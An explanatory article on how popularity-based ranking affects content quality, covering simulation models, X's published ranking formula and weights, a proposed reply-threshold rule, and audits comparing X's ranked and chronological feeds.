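A steeper ranking would be better still if the list were in perfect order, but luck influences the order from the start. Suppose that b = 0.3 and s = 1, and that a mediocre item has taken a clear lead. It now receives 0.3 × 13.4%, or 4%, of all choices through popularity alone, while the second item receives 2%. Choices based on quality add at most 0.14%, so the second item can never catch up, even if it is perfect.

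Farther down the list, people choose items in neighbouring ranks for their popularity almost equally often, so differences in quality can determine their order. An item ranked 21st overtakes the one ranked 20th if its quality is 0.1 higher.

Early luck therefore fixes only the first few places, even at the best settings. At s = 1, about 31% of popularity-based choices go to the top five, and most of the rest go to parts of the list where the order reflects quality. At s = 2, the top five receive 89%, so average quality depends heavily on a few items that happened to start well. Ciampaglia and colleagues observed this in their simulations, where average quality stopped improving early at s = 2 but kept rising at s = 1.

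Raising b makes the problem worse because top-ranked items gain more from their position and fewer choices based on quality are left to sort the list.

Kendall's τ between popularity and quality, which Ciampaglia and colleagues call the algorithm's "faithfulness", barely reflects this. More popularity weighting always lowers τ, but only slightly until b is large. Nematzadeh and colleagues explain that when s is large, most items never reach the top, so the users who choose them are nearly all judging by quality. The popularity of these items therefore follows their quality, which keeps τ high even though the few items that most users choose may be poor.

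Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate s from how quickly engagement falls with a post's position in the feed, then adjust b to suit. But their simulation uses a fixed set of items whose quality never changes. A platform would also have to supply the quality-based choices without a direct measure of quality.

Another option is to show people more of what is not yet popular. *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers* simulates content creators competing for followers and reports that strong popularity weighting left many creators with only about a 50% chance of a fair outcome. Giving less popular creators slightly more visibility improved the chances of the better ones and slightly hurt the worst.

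### Choosing the best of a few items

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, model a market in which popularity determines which items a user looks at, and the user then chooses among them by quality. Each user inspects K items and always chooses the best. The items are drawn with probability proportional to r^(−s), where r is an item's popularity rank and a larger s favors top-ranked items more strongly. The chosen item's popularity rises by one, which may change the ranking for the next user.

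If popularity has no influence on users' choices (s = 0), inspecting two items is enough for popularity to end up in exact order of quality, whatever happens early on. With four items, for example, the best wins all three of its possible pairings, the second-best wins two, the third wins one and the worst wins none. Over many choices, popularity settles into the same order.

A little popularity weighting can keep the second-best item ranked above the best. Suppose a video service offers 100 films with popularity weighting s = 0.5, each user inspects two, and the second-best film has taken first place from the best. Users who see both choose the best film, but with 100 films few users see both. Each of these two films usually appears beside a weaker one and is chosen. The second-best film appears more often because it ranks higher, so it gets about 10% of all choices and the best film only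 about 7.5%, which keeps the second-best film in first place.

Inspecting more films increases the chance that a user sees the top two together. Gaeta and colleagues calculate that users of this service would need to inspect at least nine of the 100 films to guarantee the right order. When s is above 0 and no greater than 1, the number needed grows without limit as the catalogue grows, and the researchers call this range harmful. At s = 1, inspecting three items is enough for catalogues of up to 19, while a catalogue of 50 needs four.

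Above s = 1, the number needed stays small however large the catalogue is. As s increases, this number falls back to two, provided that the same item cannot appear twice in one user's selection. Users then nearly always see the most popular items together. If the best item is in second place, they compare it directly with the leader and choose it. The drawback is that the best item eventually takes over the market and other good items get little attention.

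These results depend on users who compare items. Gaeta and colleagues also added naive users, who take whatever is most popular. If naive users make up at least half the population, the others can't guarantee the right order however much they inspect, because even if they always found the best item, that item could at most match the current leader.

When careful users spread their choices widely, a worse item can stay on top even if far fewer users take the bestseller without looking. With 100 items, s = 0 and two items inspected, the best item gets only 0.02 percentage points more of the choices than the second-best. The second-best item then stays on top if about one user in 5,000 (0.02%) takes the bestseller without looking. If careful users inspect ten items, keeping the second-best item on top takes about 0.9% of users.

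### Why the models disagree about mild weighting

Ciampaglia and colleagues found that mild popularity weighting can help quality, while Gaeta and colleagues call it harmful, but "mild" means different things in the two studies. For Ciampaglia and colleagues, it means that a minority of choices depend on popularity (b around 0.3), while for Gaeta and colleagues it means that attention falls only slowly with rank (s between 0 and 1). The results from Ciampaglia and colleagues' model do not favour values of s below 1 either.

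When popularity has no influence, both models give an average quality of about two-thirds of the maximum, because choosing the better of two random items selects each item almost exactly in proportion to its quality.

At s = 1, the two groups seem to disagree mainly because they define success differently. Gaeta and colleagues require every item to end up in the right place. With ten items and two inspected, they found three wrong orders that can persist, all of which rearrange only the best three items. Kendall's τ is still 0.96 if one pair of neighbours swaps places, and 0.87 if the top three are reversed. Average quality would remain high in both cases. Early luck also fixes the first few places in the model of Ciampaglia and colleagues, but they count a rise in average quality as success.

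The two models do disagree above s = 1. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, users always compare several items, so concentrating attention on the leaders helps the best one win. In the other model, a user choosing by popularity makes no comparison. As s increases, this user behaves more like a naive user, and concentrating attention only strengthens whichever item is ahead. A steep popularity ranking is therefore much safer if people compare the top items than if they take the first one they see.

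Music Lab offers a rough check. With a sorted list, visitors were about ten times as likely to listen to the top song as to one in the middle, which corresponds to an s of about 0.7. This is in the harmful range, and the median visitor listened to only one song. In the third experiment, visitors listened to about twice as many songs on average as in the second, and success seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, as would be expected from Gaeta and colleagues' model. But the third experiment had only two worlds to compare, and its visitors differed in other ways.

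Neither model closely matches a social media feed. Gaeta and colleagues assume that users never misjudge the items they inspect and the catalogue never changes. Their guarantees also apply only in the long run. In one of their simulations, ten items took about a million choices to settle. When they divided users into groups with different tastes, the system often had several possible outcomes, and no single order could satisfy everyone.

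### The same ranking on four kinds of platform

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which new posts keep arriving. It compares a chronological feed with one ranked by number of reshares, on four network structures named after real platforms. In the Reddit-like structure, users post to groups. The Facebook-like one combines friends, groups and pages, and the Twitter-like one has only followers. In the TikTok-like structure, every post can enter every user's feed.

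Each simulation had about 10,000 users and 10,000 steps, with one user active at each step. Each feed held ten posts. The quality of new posts ranged evenly from −1 (misleading) to +1 (informative), and each user reshared only posts above a personal quality threshold. The researchers ran every combination ten times. The table shows the percentage of posts that anyone saw and the average quality of posts, weighted by how many users saw them.

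| Structure | Posts seen, chronological | Posts seen, by popularity | Quality, chronological | Quality, by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.382 | 0.032 |

The collapse on the TikTok-like structure happened because the first posts filled everyone's feeds and collected reshares. New posts started with none, so they could not displace the old ones, and almost all the posts that users saw came from the first few steps. Each run produced about 4,460 posts, and 0.2% of that is about nine, roughly enough to fill one feed. Average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs, and some runs ended up with better content than the chronological average, so the collapse does not show that the ranking favoured bad posts.

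Early luck thus determined nearly all of the selection. Nine posts drawn at random from a quality range of −1 to +1 have an expected average of zero, and ten such draws would typically differ by about as much as the ten runs did. The average of 0.032 is therefore what we would expect if quality played no part in the selection. If the ranking had systematically favoured misleading posts, the average would have been clearly negative.

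The size of the fall, from 0.382 to 0.032, is less certain because the simulation seems to have ignored posts that nobody reshared. More than 99% of the posts it counted as seen had been reshared at least once. On the TikTok-like structure, every new post should have entered every feed, yet only 16.9% counted as having reached anyone in the chronological version. Because users reshare selectively, ignoring unshared posts would raise the chronological average, so the fall may overstate the change in what users saw. This would not explain why the ranked runs differed so much from one another.

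On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures, a post has to pass from user to user before it can collect many reshares. Saeed and colleagues suggest that this filters out poor posts before the ranking promotes the rest. The gains in average quality are small, at 0.07 and 0.06 on a two-unit scale. But the researchers' regression analysis, which accounts for many users seeing the same post, finds no clear change on the Facebook-like structure and a slight fall in quality on the Twitter-like one. The higher averages may therefore come from a few good posts that very many users saw.

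The lack of any effect on the Reddit-like structure may be weak evidence about Reddit itself. The simulated network had 10,000 users but only 2,000 links between users and groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group. No post reached more than seven feeds. The order of posts hardly mattered because there were so few to show.

The results also depend on users' good judgement. A post of quality 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 75% of users, while one of quality −0.5 exceeds the threshold of only 25%. If users were more willing to reshare attractive falsehoods, the filter that helped on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures could reduce quality instead.

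Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms combine popularity with recency, personalisation and other signals. Their simulated ranking has no personalisation, so on the TikTok-like structure everyone competes for places in effectively the same list. A personalised system would show different posts to different people, so more posts could find an audience. The simulated ranking also does not depend on a post's age, and each user acts only about once on average, which leaves little time for correction. A rule that lowered posts as they aged would eventually remove the first ten posts from everyone's feeds and give later ones a chance.

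## How X's formula scores a post

X ranks posts by the reactions it predicts they will get, rather than by their past popularity. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. Outsiders can therefore study the calculation and simulate changes to it.

### From candidates to a score

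On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which changed its name to X that July, published much of the code for its ranked "For You" feed. Twitter described how it ranks posts in a blog post. A light ranker, which is a simple and fast statistical model, helps narrow hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates. For posts from followed accounts, this ranker relies mostly on how likely the user is to interact with the author. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then uses thousands of details about each candidate to estimate the probabilities of ten reactions.

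Twitter ran this process about 5 billion times a day and served more than 150 billion posts, or roughly 30 per run. So only about 2% of the candidates reached the screen each time.

The score for one post and one user is a weighted sum:

S = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

The published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. According to the newsletter helloai, the weight was about +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and about −369 for a report. With a weight of −369, a 0.1% chance that the user will report a post lowers its score by 0.369.

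These numbers were not in the code itself. Twitter adjusted them often and therefore stored them separately, according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release. The company had to publish them in another file, which it soon updated.

### Two posts compared

Suppose the neural network makes the following predictions for two posts. The last two rows give their scores, counting only replies, reposts and likes.

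| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a repost | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.335 | 0.305 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.250 | 0.135 |

With the 2023 weights, the calculation is:

- A: 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.335
- B: 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.305

B is twice as likely to get a reply, but A ranks higher because of its likes and reposts. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0 and leaving the others unchanged increases A's lead from about 10% to 85%.

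B would rank first if the reply weight were above 16.5. At a weight of 20, for example, B would lead by 0.435 to 0.400. But A could regain first place without any more replies if its chance of a like rose from 30% to 38%. Raising the reply weight only increases the number of likes needed to make up for a missing reply.

### The 2026 versions

On 20 January 2026 X published a rewritten system. According to X, the system now predicts a user's reactions from their history of likes, replies and other actions, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as X's own Grok. It no longer uses any of the details that engineers once selected by hand. The model evaluates each post separately, so the score does not depend on which other posts are available.

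A post's score is still a weighted sum, but the list of predicted reactions now includes dwell, meaning that the user pauses on the post. The 2023 formula apparently left dwell out. Narayanan approved of that omission because people pause on trashy content they would never choose to share.

X did not publish the new weights until 13 August 2026, when it added them to the public code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Li and Gao report that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0 and a quote (a repost with the user's own comment) now has the same weight as a reply. The 5.0 row in the table above therefore shows the effect of only one change, not the score that X's full August formula would give.

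The weights have since changed again. Peter Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of the December 2026 code, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", which was −43.2 in August. On these figures, a 1% chance that the user will mark a post "not interested" cancels a 79% chance of a like.

Mick also describes a new label for posts that seem to fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards these posts' scores, but Mick could not confirm that X had turned this rule on. Another rule, which was switched off, would cut a post's score by 70% if it came from an account the user does not follow and had more than seven reposts per 100 likes.

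### Can likes make up for missing replies?

Li and Gao argue that adding the reactions together gives unreliable sources an advantage. They classify replies and quotes as thoughtful because the user has to write something, and likes and reposts as instant because they take one click. The distinction comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

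In a weighted sum, likes can substitute for replies at a fixed rate. With the 2023 weights, 27 likes count as much as one reply, however many replies the post is likely to attract. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. So no choice of positive weights can make replies a requirement.

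This helps unreliable sources only if their posts depend more on instant reactions. To test whether they do, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled 2.2% of the posts by checking the websites they linked to against published lists of unreliable sites and their own list of mainstream news outlets. They compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had received the same total engagement.

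| Average per post | Low credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The difference is in the right direction for the argument, but it is only half a reply per post. The percentages in the last row exclude likes. With likes included, replies make up about 12% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 15% for high-credibility ones, based on the averages in the table.

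The cause may be who posted the links rather than the credibility of the sources. Posts by accounts with many followers attract relatively more replies, and Li and Gao found that this pattern was stronger than the one for unreliable links. They matched posts by total engagement but not by follower count, so part of the difference could arise if links to mainstream news come more often from prominent accounts.

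In a sample of 18,884 labelled posts, the average low-credibility post received about a third as many views as the average high-credibility one. Li and Gao's reconstruction of X's formula also gave low-credibility posts a lower average score than high-credibility ones in the matched comparison (3.9 compared with 4.4). Li and Gao claim that unreliable sources would receive even less exposure if a high score required replies.

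### The threshold rule

Li and Gao's proposed rule multiplies the ordinary score S by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a gate:

new score = S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/0.5))

T is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is the threshold. The gate is 0.5 when T equals θ, close to 1 when T is much larger, and close to 0 when T is much smaller.

If neither post attracts quotes, T is 0.135 for A and 0.27 for B. Li and Gao set θ to 1 in their main test. The gate is then about 0.15 for A and 0.19 for B, which reduces A's score to 0.050 and B's to 0.057. B now ranks first, although the weights have not changed.

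Li and Gao built a simplified version of the 2023 ranker to estimate the effect on unreliable sources. Their version predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They applied it to 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts from the election data. In the simulation, a post's exposure is proportional to its score, and a post with the median score gets about 101 exposures. They chose the settings so that the number of replies per post matched the real data.

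The table shows how much each change to the formula changed the difference in average exposure between low-credibility and high-credibility posts (low minus high). A negative number means that low-credibility posts lost exposure relative to high-credibility posts.

| Change to the formula | Change in the difference (exposures per post) |
|---|---|
| Threshold on replies and quotes | −37.8 |
| Instant reactions only multiply the score from replies and quotes | −16.1 |
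| Penalty for a high ratio of instant to thoughtful reactions | −2.6 |
| Reply weight halved | +1.5 |

In Li and Gao's validation sample, low-credibility posts already received less exposure than high-credibility ones under the ordinary formula, so a rule that counts against them widens the gap between the two groups. Li and Gao, however, describe the negative results as narrowing it.

The figure of −37.8 also makes the effect look bigger than it is. The simulation measures every score against the median, which the gate lowers, so posts that pass the threshold gain extra exposure. Li and Gao therefore also calculated shares of a fixed total exposure. Low-credibility posts lost 5.0% of their share when θ was 1 and 8.1% when θ was 2, while high-credibility posts gained 3.9% and 6.4%. These changes imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% of all exposure to 42% and 41%.

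Compared with the threshold rule, X's ordinary formula amplifies low-credibility sources by about 5% to 9%, which is a modest effect for a proposed explanation of why misinformation spreads faster.

### Changing the weights instead

Li and Gao tried 2,083 other sets of weights for the same four reactions. About 74% of them helped low-credibility posts, and only 1% achieved even half the effect of the threshold. The best set achieved 74.6% of that effect, but only by ignoring every reaction except quotes. Among sets whose ordering of posts had a correlation of at least 0.95 with X's published ordering, the best achieved 24.3%. With a minimum correlation of 0.90, the best achieved 64.0%, so the case against changing the weights depends partly on how much reordering a platform will accept.

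X's own change in August 2026 made almost no difference in the simulation. With replies and quotes both at 5.0, the gap shifted by 0.8 exposures in favour of low-credibility posts, which is within the margin of error. The new order of posts had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one. A lower reply weight can matter for an individual pair, as with posts A and B, but such changes largely cancelled out across thousands of posts. The simulation has no equivalent of copied links or most of X's other reactions, so it cannot show the effect of the full August formula.

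Li and Gao's explanation is that likes and reposts give unreliable sources their advantage by making up for missing replies. If so, removing likes and reposts from the sum should eliminate most of that advantage. One result counts against this: when Li and Gao set both weights to zero, the change had only 6.9% of the threshold's effect.

A second test supports the same conclusion. It used a placebo threshold that required likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes, to check whether the original worked simply because high-credibility posts attract more reactions of every kind. The placebo reduced low-credibility exposure by about 25.7, which is 12.1 less than the original threshold and two-thirds of its effect. Most of the original threshold's effect therefore seems to come from favouring posts with high predicted engagement of any type.

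Li and Gao instead emphasise that their gate lowered posts that depended on instant reactions, while the placebo raised them, so the two rules did not act on the same posts. This supports the claim that the choice of reaction matters, but only for the remaining third of the effect.

### How far the simulation resembles a feed

Li and Gao report that their main result held in 46 variations of the simulation, with different training data, ranker designs and numbers of users. Most of these variations share the same simplified account of how posts spread. A post's score fixes its total exposure in advance, so reposts bring it no new viewers. This is why changing the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000 made no difference. Every post's exposure also fades at the same rate, so the simulation cannot show that one kind of post spreads faster than another.

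The simulated ranker's predictions also differ from X's. The ranker uses 18 facts about the author, the post and the time, and none about the viewer. It predicted an average reply probability of 24% for the matched low-credibility posts and 28% for the high-credibility ones. These posts received only about two replies each, so the predictions would be right for individual viewers only if about seven people had seen each post. Across the whole election collection, posts averaged 3.8 replies per 2,108 views, a reply rate of less than 0.2%. A threshold that suits the simulated predictions would be far too high for a system that predicts what one viewer will do, so X would have to choose its own.

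Li and Gao also expect that the threshold won't reduce a platform's engagement. At θ = 1, expected engagement per exposure rose by 17.4%, and the top 10% of posts stayed the same as under the ordinary formula. But the engagement figure comes from the ranker's own predictions, not from real users' responses. The threshold may also be harmless to engagement mainly because it has little effect on what people see. If a feed shows only about 2% of its candidates, reordering posts below the top 10% will barely change the feed, though this comparison is rough because each X user has a different pool of candidates.

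### Unreliable sources and misleading claims

The labels in the simulation describe websites, so Li and Gao ran a separate test on individual claims. They had a language model rate 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, without telling it how credible the sources were. The threshold lowered the misleading posts slightly less than the others.

They repeated the test with Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Of 851 posts with at least one note, 805 had a note calling them misleading. Posts with notes depended less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the threshold would again have lowered them slightly less. Li and Gao conclude that predicted reactions contain little information about whether a claim is true, and they do not present the rule as a misinformation detector.

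One possible reason is that people reply to misleading posts to dispute them. Li and Gao treat every reply as thoughtful, but a reply can also be an insult or a single word, and audits of X's feed provide evidence that replies can signal anger. Li and Gao tested four ways of dividing reactions into thoughtful and instant ones. Low-credibility sources lost exposure under all four, so the result for sources does not depend on one exact division, but these tests do not establish that replies are thoughtful. X's label for posts that fish for replies suggests that the company also sees some replies as a poor sign of quality.

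As a possible remedy, Li and Gao trained a text classifier on the 400 rated posts and combined it with the threshold. When they gave the classifier full weight, it lowered misleading posts but reversed the threshold's effect on posts that depended on instant reactions. When they gave it a small weight, the combination lowered both kinds of posts. But 400 examples from one election are too few to show that the classifier would work on other subjects.

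### What the published code reveals

Li and Gao chose election data from 2024 because they understood X to be using the system it had published in 2023. Whether X was still using that system is hard to verify. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in March 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the original public repository has received only two substantial updates since, in July 2023 and September 2025.

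Those dates come from Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who examined how much of X's working system the September 2025 code reveals. The repository has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source, ignoring code the current system no longer uses. They found 13 dead ends, where the working code depended on something X had not published.

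The example is a reply written by a paying subscriber and considered for someone who does not follow the author. The code requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old. By default, it multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from unfollowed accounts and by 0.75 again for replies. This leaves 56% of the original score, unless X has set different values in the live system. The original score cannot be calculated, because the model that predicts the reactions runs on a service outside the published code.

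The published code was also missing the real values of the weights, which are stored elsewhere. All 30 weights are set to 0.0 by default, so the formula as published gives both post A and post B a score of 0.

The 2025 code also refers to labels from Grok, X's language model, for spam, low quality and "slop". If X turns the filters on, posts that Grok labels as spam disappear from the feed. The code does not define these labels or include Grok's instructions, so outsiders cannot check how often the filters remove legitimate posts.

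Code that X no longer uses can be misleading as well. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the repository no longer defines, all in leftover files from 2023. By 2025, X had removed some of the rules in its first release, including one that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned in 2023 that doubling a post's score does not double its reach, since the effect depends on which other posts it competes with and how users respond. The ranking model still uses whether an author pays, but the code does not show how much it matters.

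Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new repository that X opened in January 2026. The most obvious omission was the weights, which X has since added in its August release. The public code is now 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. But calculating a score requires predictions as well as weights. The example supplies the probabilities for A and B, whereas for a real post they come from a model trained on users' behaviour. In May 2026 X published a small trained version with two layers, which outsiders can run, but its predictions may not match those of the full model.

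Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also questions whether releasing part of the code will settle complaints about whose posts X promotes, because Grok's role in choosing posts remains unclear. The December 2026 code still has dead ends of the kind that Bekavac and Mayer describe. It omits the final switch for the rule on posts that fish for replies, so Mick could not tell whether those posts were already losing their reply points.

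## What X's feed shows compared with a chronological one

Researchers cannot tell from the published formula which posts people see, so they have recorded actual feeds. X offers every user a ranked feed ("For You") and a chronological one ("Following"), so researchers can compare what the same person gets from each. Six audits with data from 2023 and 2024 measured hostility, political slant, clashes with users' values or the reliability of news sources, but none checked whether individual posts were true.

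### Anger and hostility

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the user's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order.

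The table shows the share of political tweets in each feed that readers judged to have each property. "Hostile" means the author attacked political opponents.

| Political tweets that were | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

Angry and hostile tweets were each about a fifth more common in the ranked feed. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. The ranking increased tweets from the other side more than tweets from users' own side, so it did not shut users off from their opponents. But users said the ranked tweets made them feel slightly worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary).

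A chronological feed reflects whom users chose to follow, but not which of those accounts' tweets they want. Someone who follows a politician may enjoy the angry tweets and skip the ones about committee hearings, and a ranking that favours anger would suit that person. Milli and colleagues therefore asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, so their stated wishes do not explain the extra political anger.

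The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, nearly all the drop in partisan tweets came from removing the other side's tweets. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side did not.

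Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. Suppose a user says yes to 13 of the 20 tweets. Any ten of the 13 satisfy the user's stated preferences equally well, so a ten-tweet feed can leave out the three most hostile. With this rule, the feed scored just as well on stated preferences, was far less divisive and did not reinforce echo chambers. But half of the 20 tweets came from Twitter's ranking, and a platform could choose from a much larger pool.

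### Links to unreliable websites

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, by Giulio Corsi of the University of Cambridge, covers two weeks in January 2023, when Twitter had just started to release each tweet's view count. Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change and identified those that linked to websites with low or high credibility ratings. Corsi then sorted the tweets into 16 groups, using four levels of author follower count and four levels of engagement, and compared low- and high-credibility tweets within each group.

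Low-credibility tweets received 19.2% more views on average in the COVID-19 data and 95.8% more in the climate data. Most of the difference came from the group with the most followers and the most engagement, where low-credibility tweets received 30% more views in the COVID-19 data and 129% more in the climate data.

It is hard to tell how much of this lead the ranking caused. The view counts cover all of Twitter, including chronological feeds. The follower groups are also broad, and the top quarter could include accounts with ten thousand followers and accounts with ten million. Matching tweets by engagement makes the result ambiguous too. If two tweets have 100 likes each, but one has 1,192 views and the other 1,000, Twitter may have given the first tweet extra exposure, or its viewers may have been less inclined to like it.

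Matching posts by engagement also leaves out any views that unreliable posts gain by provoking more reactions. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that when the same user linked to both higher- and lower-quality news sites, the lower-quality links consistently attracted more engagement.

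Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*. In late 2023, they recorded what 243 American users saw on X for three weeks. After a normal first week, their browser extension restricted each user to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for the second week and to the other feed for the third. They identified news by its links to outlets that the company Ad Fontes Media rates for political bias and reliability.

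News links made up 3.26% of posts in the chronological condition and 0.94% in the ranked one. The outlets in the ranked condition were also more moderate, by about 1.2 points on a scale where the *New York Times* is 8 points from the centre and the right-wing site Newsmax is 21. They also agreed less with users' own politics. Wang and colleagues measured this by multiplying each outlet's bias by the user's ideology, with negative numbers for the left. A *New York Times* link (−8.13) scores about +24 for an extremely liberal user (−3) and about −8 for a slightly conservative one (+1). Scores averaged 2.8 points higher in the chronological condition.

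The paper's abstract also describes the ranked news as slightly more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant. The "higher quality" in the title therefore refers to political balance rather than accuracy.

The two studies are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Suppose that in both feeds, one news link in ten leads to an unreliable site. Per 1,000 posts, a user would see about 3.3 unreliable links in the chronological feed and 0.9 in the ranked one. Unreliable links would be 71% rarer in the ranked feed, even though its news was no more reliable.

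Corsi's comparison would not show whether X had cut the views of all posts with links by the same proportion. If X cut them by 70%, a low-credibility tweet with 1,192 views would fall to 358 and a high-credibility one with 1,000 would fall to 300. The low-credibility tweet would still have 19% more views.

The studies could conflict on whether ranking raises the share of unreliable links in the news that remains. If that share starts at 10% and ranking gives unreliable links 19% more views than reliable ones, it rises to 11.7%. With the climate figure, it rises to about 18%. Wang and colleagues found no sign of such a shift, but at a rate of 0.94% their participants saw only about 11 to 14 news links each during the ranked week. A study of that size could easily miss the smaller change. X may also have altered its ranking between January and November.

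Both studies also leave out falsehoods posted without a link, and in Wang and colleagues' ranked condition, 99% of posts had no link to a rated news site. During the first week, when participants used X as usual, two-thirds of the posts they saw were outside both feeds, for instance on profile pages.

### Fewer news outlets, more activists

The loss of news links is part of a larger change in whose posts people see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred American users in the summer of 2023.

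| Posts from | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the ranking reduced posts from news outlets by 58%, and increased those from activists by 27% and from entertainment accounts by 22%. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one.

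In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected and found a similar pattern. To balance a sample that mostly leaned left, they paired all 188 right-leaning users with 188 left-leaning users of similar age, education and income. In the chronological feeds, six of the ten accounts that reached the most users belonged to news organisations, including the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten for the ranked feeds, where the commentators Jack Posobiec and the Hodgetwins took some of their places.

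The ranked feeds also drew on about half as many accounts (11,800 compared with 22,900). Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. Ranking based on people's reactions concentrated exposure on fewer sources, much as download rankings concentrated listening on a few songs in the Music Lab experiment.

Neither research team rated the accuracy of posts by activists or news outlets, so the findings don't show whether replacing news outlets with activists makes a feed less accurate. It easily could, but activists sometimes post accurate information and news outlets make mistakes.

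### Political slant

In the data from Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. The ranking therefore moved these users' feeds to the right, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds.

Morosini and colleagues measured slant in November 2024, just after the US presidential election, using 1,120 test accounts. The language model GPT-4o ran the accounts according to 14 personas. Each account browsed for about ten minutes eight times a day, and together they saw more than 200,000 posts. In the table, "toxic" posts are those that an automated classifier rated as abusive, and "polarising" posts set social or political groups against each other in a moral conflict. The last three columns give amplification relative to the chronological feed.

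| Content | Share of chronological feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

Toxic content was amplified most, but it was rare, so the feed showed only about 1.5 more toxic posts per hundred. Right-leaning content gained about 3.5 posts per hundred and polarising content 4.5. The only negative figure outside the margin of error is for left-leaning posts shown to right-leaning accounts.

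X's ranking amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. A ranking that gave users more of what they agreed with would have amplified left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts. The election might have made right-leaning posts unusually popular that month, but the 2023 data show a shift in the same direction.

Efstratiou and colleagues investigated why right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking in February 2023. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. They lost visibility if they had a verification badge from before Musk's takeover, as many businesses and officials did. Once the researchers controlled for these factors, the right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared.

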